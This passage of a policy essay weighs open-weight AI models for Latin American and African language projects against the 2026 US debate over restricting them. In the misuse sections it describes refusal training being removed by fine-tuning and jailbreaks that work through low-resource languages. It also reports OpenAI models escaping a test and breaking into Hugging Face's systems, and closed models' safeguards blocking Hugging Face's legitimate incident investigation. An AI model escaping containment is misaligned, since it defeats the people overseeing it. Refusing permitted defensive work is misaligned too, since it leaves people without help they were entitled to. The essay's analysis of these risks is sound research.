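TeleSemana reports that Microsoft is giving CENIA $250,000 in credits for Azure, the cloud service where the model already runs. The credits would cover renting two H200s for almost three and a half years, but they expire in February 2027. Microsoft and CENIA have a two-year cooperation agreement, but the only contribution announced so far is for this first phase.

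### Who has the capacity?

Sceptics say open weights help only people who already have chips, electricity, skilled staff, data and long-term funding. NTIA gave a similar caveat about compute and skills. Latam-GPT shows that some of these requirements are harder to meet than others.

Groups can rent chips, but few in poor countries have the money. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), on an index of AI in 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries, reports that Brazil has 92% of the region's computing capacity. The Social Science Research Council cites a UN Development Programme analysis that found that only about 5% of African AI researchers had the compute they needed. The rest relied on shared or free tools.

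Electricity is a relatively small expense. An H200 draws about 700 watts, so training Latam-GPT would have used some 61,000 kilowatt-hours before cooling, which would cost about $12,000 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Unreliable supply is probably a bigger problem than price, though a group that rents chips abroad avoids this problem.

Latin America had the skilled people for at least one project. All 20 countries in the index have master's programmes in AI, and 14 have doctoral programmes. Keeping those people is harder when companies in richer countries pay more. Keeping governments interested is also harder. Boric left office a month after the launch. Rivero recalls a South American fibre-optic network, announced in 2009, that governments never built because of political disputes and a lack of money.

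Even a good model that someone can afford to run may go unused. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a report for the think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg (2026) draw on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. They describe countries trying to use AI despite scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, and they treat the gap between what AI can do and what it does there as the more consequential problem. A clinic with access to open weights may still lack staff with time to try a new tool. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies and would do better to help businesses adopt what exists. This argument applies more to a regional supercomputer than to a small adaptation like Sunflower.

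The best of advocates' three replies is that useful models keep getting smaller. Gemma 4 31B is less than half the size of Latam-GPT and beat it on three of the four tests above. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card. At the same precision, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 2 gigabytes and can run on many phones. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, favours small models for African workers because a model on a handset "cannot be turned off by a directive in Washington". But a phone-sized model holds less knowledge, and someone still has to collect the data and train it.

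The second reply is to share computers. Rivero reports that the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile invested $10 million in a supercomputing centre. But Particle's *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America* puts the machine's cost at $4.5–5 million and says that CENIA trained the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud. For $10 million, CENIA could rent enough chips to repeat the model's training about 28 times. A public machine makes financial sense only if many groups keep it busy for years, though local engineers also learn from it.

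A company can also host an open model and charge for its use. Featherless AI offers Latam-GPT this way (*Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0*, 2026), so a small organisation can try it without renting chips all year. In Kenya, a service called Fikra runs AI models for African developers and takes payment through the mobile-money system M-Pesa (Whitehead, *Kenya's Fikra API brings AI inference to African developers*, 2026). Customers of a hosted model are again paying to use an API, but if they dislike one host's prices, they can use the same model through another.

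A closed model offers no such alternative. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party*, writes that people in the Democratic Republic of Congo had the devices and skills to use Anthropic's Claude but could not officially do so until September 2026, because the company had not permitted it.

### Depending on the maker of the base model

Latam-GPT is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, so CENIA and anyone who builds on its model must follow Meta's licence. The licence allows commercial use but forbids certain applications, and it requires the name of any model built on Llama to begin with "Llama". The official name of CENIA's release is therefore Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

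The more serious dependence is on new model releases. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-70B* page ranks the base model 6th of 67 when it came out and 180th of 247 in 2026. In an earlier post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base, however good the regional data. CENIA could repeat the training on a newer 31-billion-parameter model for around $160,000, but only because another company chose to publish that model. CENIA's corpus would stay useful longer than any of these models, and CENIA promised in the model card to publish it.

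African developers seem to treat this dependence as a practical matter. Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes a *New York Times* report that thousands of them turned to Chinese models in the past year because those models are cheap and free to modify. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, counts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, against 83,000 from Google's. Munga argues that developers choose on affordability, access and control, and would switch if American companies offered something better. Sunbird's move to Gemma fits this, since the small Gemma models need less compute, fit on phones and handle speech as well as text.

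Because Sunbird can switch models easily, it doesn't depend on any one company. But it would still be vulnerable if the few companies that make strong open models all stopped publishing them, or if governments restricted such models, as some proposed in 2026.

### Open models without open data

CENIA's plan to publish its corpus would not suit every community. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read sentences aloud, and gathered about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It trained a speech recogniser with open-source software but did not release the recordings. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, Te Hiku is the data's guardian and any use must benefit Māori.

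Te Hiku's reason was partly historical, since colonial governments had taken Māori land and punished children for speaking the language at school. Te Hiku did not want foreign companies to take the recordings and sell the language back to its speakers. Its staff also criticised OpenAI for training Whisper on Māori speech from the web without asking. Sunbird used the same open-weight model to transcribe Ugandan radio, so a release that Te Hiku saw as appropriation also gave another community a free tool.

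Open weights suit a group in Te Hiku's position well because it can adapt a model without handing over its recordings, whereas Iceland's volunteers gave their corrections to OpenAI. Such a group may also have to keep the adapted weights private, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

Keeping data private also has a drawback. Araujo hopes that Latin America will publish enough about itself for every future model to learn about the region. Speakers who withhold recordings of their language give up that kind of improvement, and Te Hiku accepted that loss. If a language has few speakers and no organisation like Te Hiku, keeping its data private could mean that nobody builds anything for it.

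## Misuse and the 2026 debate over restricting open weights

Sunbird built its Ugandan models on Alibaba's Qwen, so it had a stake in an argument that began in Washington in July 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, after senior US officials had threatened to act against Chinese AI companies.

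### What Washington considered

Most of the ideas were a year old. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could issue a warning about the labs, to put American companies off using their models.
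- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could target the models with its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 had strengthened the position of the colleagues they used to overrule.

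Supporters of action cited two main concerns, theft and security risks such as cyberattacks and possible hidden backdoors in the models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covert "industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained a model on Fable's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that Kratsios also defended open models and ordinary distillation. There was also a commercial motive. A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

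The industry was divided. More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed a prohibition on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Anthropic did not.

The administration held back for several reasons. In June an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the White House wanted to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In August the White House completed a plan for vetting advanced models that exempts open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The plan relies on companies volunteering their closed models for review. Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies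 dominating AI than of Chinese competition (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the US government had still not blacklisted the Chinese labs over distillation. Congress was concentrating on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and a clause in the Senate's draft defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) described another bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

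In December the most ambitious proposals concerned advanced AI in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of them enacted, that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. A regulator can still order changes to a closed model after release, but approval is the last chance to act on an open-weight model. An approval rule would therefore probably place the greatest burden on American companies that publish weights.

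### What users abroad would lose

| Measure | Latest status | Likely effect on a group like Sunbird |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Considered; not used over distillation by mid-October | Could find the files elsewhere, but American websites and clouds might drop them |
| Liability for hosting | Considered in 2025 and revived in July 2026; not adopted | Would need its own machines or a host outside the US |
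| Limits on government purchases | DeepSeek barred from Pentagon systems; wider bills pending | Would lose US agencies as users |
| Approval before release | Bill pending | Fewer or later American base models |
| Voluntary vetting | Excludes open models | None |

The Senate's defence clause covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, including by fine-tuning, and Alibaba is on its list of companies. The Pentagon would therefore have to avoid Sunflower, which is based on an Alibaba model, even though Ugandans adapted it and its main use is translation.

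Price also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) gives prices per million output tokens of $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A million of the short Luganda answers about photosynthesis would take roughly 38 million tokens. If both models used the same number of tokens for Luganda text, the answers would cost about $33 from DeepSeek and $1,900 from Fable. Cheaper closed models exist, so losing access to DeepSeek would raise costs by less than this, but the increase would still be noticeable for a public advice line.

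Hardly anyone in the Washington debate raised the interests of these users. The signatories of the July letter wrote about American factories, farms and classrooms, and mentioned other countries mainly as places where innovation might go. Meta signed the letter, although it had told NTIA in 2024 that open models could help the Global South. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* likewise opposed a ban because it would weaken American innovation and invite retaliation.

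The main exceptions were outside government. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Sharma (2026) complains that supporters of restrictions never ask why developing countries adopt Chinese models, while advocates of openness simply count the adoption as a point in their favour. Sharma, like Munga, attributes it to low cost and control. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) adds that closed models generally require a credit card, which billions of people lack. Among governments, China's made the most direct appeal to these users. The day after Kimi K3 was announced, President Xi promised to help developing countries with AI, according to the Atlantic Council. China gains if those countries build on its models.

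### The misuse objection

Withers (2024) set out an early version of the case for restricting open weights in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The case does not depend on rivalry with China. A company selling access through an API can filter requests, watch for abuse and close an abuser's account, but it can no longer do any of this once it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly leaves the underlying ability in place, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away cheaply. If someone discovers a dangerous ability later, the developer cannot recall the weights.

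The risk of misuse is hard to separate from what makes open weights useful. The preference optimisation that Sunbird used to teach its model the right title for Buganda's king can also teach a model to answer dangerous requests. Developers have no reliable way to allow one use and block the other. Even Microsoft and its co-signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and the disagreement is over how much harm follows.

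In 2024 NTIA found that the clearest harm came from open image models, which people were already using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA also discussed political deepfakes, including in India's election that year, where politicians also used the technology to address voters in many languages. The sexual images are a serious argument against publishing some image models, but that argument has little bearing on a text model for a low-resource language such as Lugbara.

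The evidence on hacking has changed more since then. Withers expected open models to fall further behind as training became more expensive and secretive, which would have limited the danger. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind. The gap in hacking may have been wider, since Kimi K3 performed significantly below other frontier models in a joint British and American test that month.

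By autumn, attackers were using open models. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The report is evidence of harm, but it does not show how many attacks would have happened without open weights, because some of the attackers had access to other models.

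### Safeguards after fine-tuning for a language

A team can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by fine-tuning Llama 2's smallest chat model on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. The share of harmful test requests the model answered rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They also weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so keeping the weights private does not prevent the problem.

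These models are old and the training data was in English, so a language adaptation could do better or worse. Latam-GPT's loss of academic knowledge suggests that heavy retraining can also erase trained refusals, but that is a guess until someone tests the adapted model for both. Restoring refusals takes examples in the new language, and most of Sunflower's instruction examples were translation tasks. Writing and checking refusals in 31 languages would be a substantial job for a small team, though probably less work than collecting the original text.

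### Who bears the harm?

Speakers of small languages may get less protection from misuse than English speakers do. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015. Hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, spread on the platform before the army drove hundreds of thousands of them out of the country in 2017. People wrote those posts without AI, but a model fluent in a small language would make similar posts easier to produce, and a platform without moderators who read the language would be slow to notice them. Victims of fraud or fake sexual images face a similar problem if the police lack the training or equipment to investigate.

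Sunflower could also help moderators by translating Lugbara posts into English. But someone has to pay for that work, and a platform that neglected the language before may choose not to.

People harmed by hacking may get no benefit from open models. An attacker using Kimi can target a hospital in Kampala whether or not anyone there has ever used an open model. Good security practice stops most attacks, but that doesn't help a hospital with no security staff. Advocates of access for poor countries should count these harms, because they fall on some of the people the policy is supposed to help.

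### How much do open weights add?

Defenders of open weights answer that open models add little marginal risk. For fraud and incitement, this depends on the language. An English-speaking fraudster gains little from an open model because closed models already write English well. Closed models are weak in Lugbara, so an adapted open model probably helps both honest and dishonest users more. The marginal-risk argument is therefore weakest for languages that closed models handle poorly, which are also the languages where the case for access is strongest.

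Restricting only the most capable open models works better against hacking and biological weapons than against some other misuses. An attacker can work in English or Chinese, so teaching a 14-billion-parameter model Lugbara adds almost nothing to those risks. The most capable open models are also far too large for most language projects. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes and needs at least ten H200 chips, which would cost about $360,000 a year to rent at $4.11 an hour each. A government could restrict models like Kimi K3 without restricting the smaller base models Sunbird uses, at least until small models become equally capable.

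Another reply is that closed models are not very safe in low-resource languages either. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the low-resource languages for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. This reduces the marginal risk of open weights, but OpenAI could fix GPT-4 for every user, while the developer of an open model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The result is a better argument for testing every model in more languages.

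### Models that no one can switch off

The counterargument about control became much stronger in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. A ministry that relied on either model would have lost it through no fault of its own. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese models will be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially when they are open.

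Closed models can also fail people defending against cyberattacks. Uren reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. A bank in Kampala would probably have at least as much trouble with closed models as this prominent American company did.

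Gladstein makes a similar argument for dissidents, who need a model that neither a company nor a government can monitor, but concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants activists need.

The US government also has limited power to take open models out of circulation. Tom's Hardware points out that copies of the files are on many sites, that users can run them offline, and that fine-tuning makes it hard to tell when a Chinese model has become a new one. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. A ban would mostly affect companies that obey it, including the American cloud providers that many African projects use, while a criminal could download Kimi elsewhere.

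Beijing could do more than Washington to restrict open weights, because it can stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models. It seems to be moving towards a tiered system, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Anyone who plans to keep adapting Chinese models should probably watch that decision more closely than the bills in Congress.

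### What communities would keep under a middle course

Some proposals try to reduce misuse without ending open release. They would leave a language community with very different things.

| What the community could do | Structured access | Limits above a capability threshold | Removing dangerous training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue pretraining on its own text | Only if the developer offers it | Yes, below the threshold | Yes |
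| Keep its text and recordings to itself | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Run the model offline | No | Yes, below the threshold | Yes |
| Keep using it if the developer withdraws | No | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, once downloaded |

Structured access would suit Iceland better than Te Hiku, which refuses to hand over its recordings. Structured access gives the developer the most power to stop abuse, but only if the developer can recognise abuse in the language. For example, a company with no one who reads Acholi would struggle to monitor an Acholi model.

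A capability threshold would harm language communities much less. Just Security suggests letting any model, including Chinese open ones, onto the market if it passes tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that users can sometimes remove safeguards in minutes, so the tests would have to include versions without them. Most models that a small team can run would presumably pass today. But once a 30-billion-parameter model can do what only Kimi can do now, a fixed threshold would start to block the models that Sunbird needs, and raising it would allow abilities that governments had considered too dangerous.

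The developer can also remove dangerous material before training, leaving less for anyone to unlock later. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the drop erased only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want to keep.

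Filtering training data looks more promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text containing such knowledge from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Sunbird's whole collection was probably similar in size to the data used in that further training, and it contained news, Bibles and radio talk shows rather than pathogen research. A team could therefore very likely add a language without restoring what the developer had removed. Filtering would not stop fraud or incitement in that language, since neither takes specialist knowledge.
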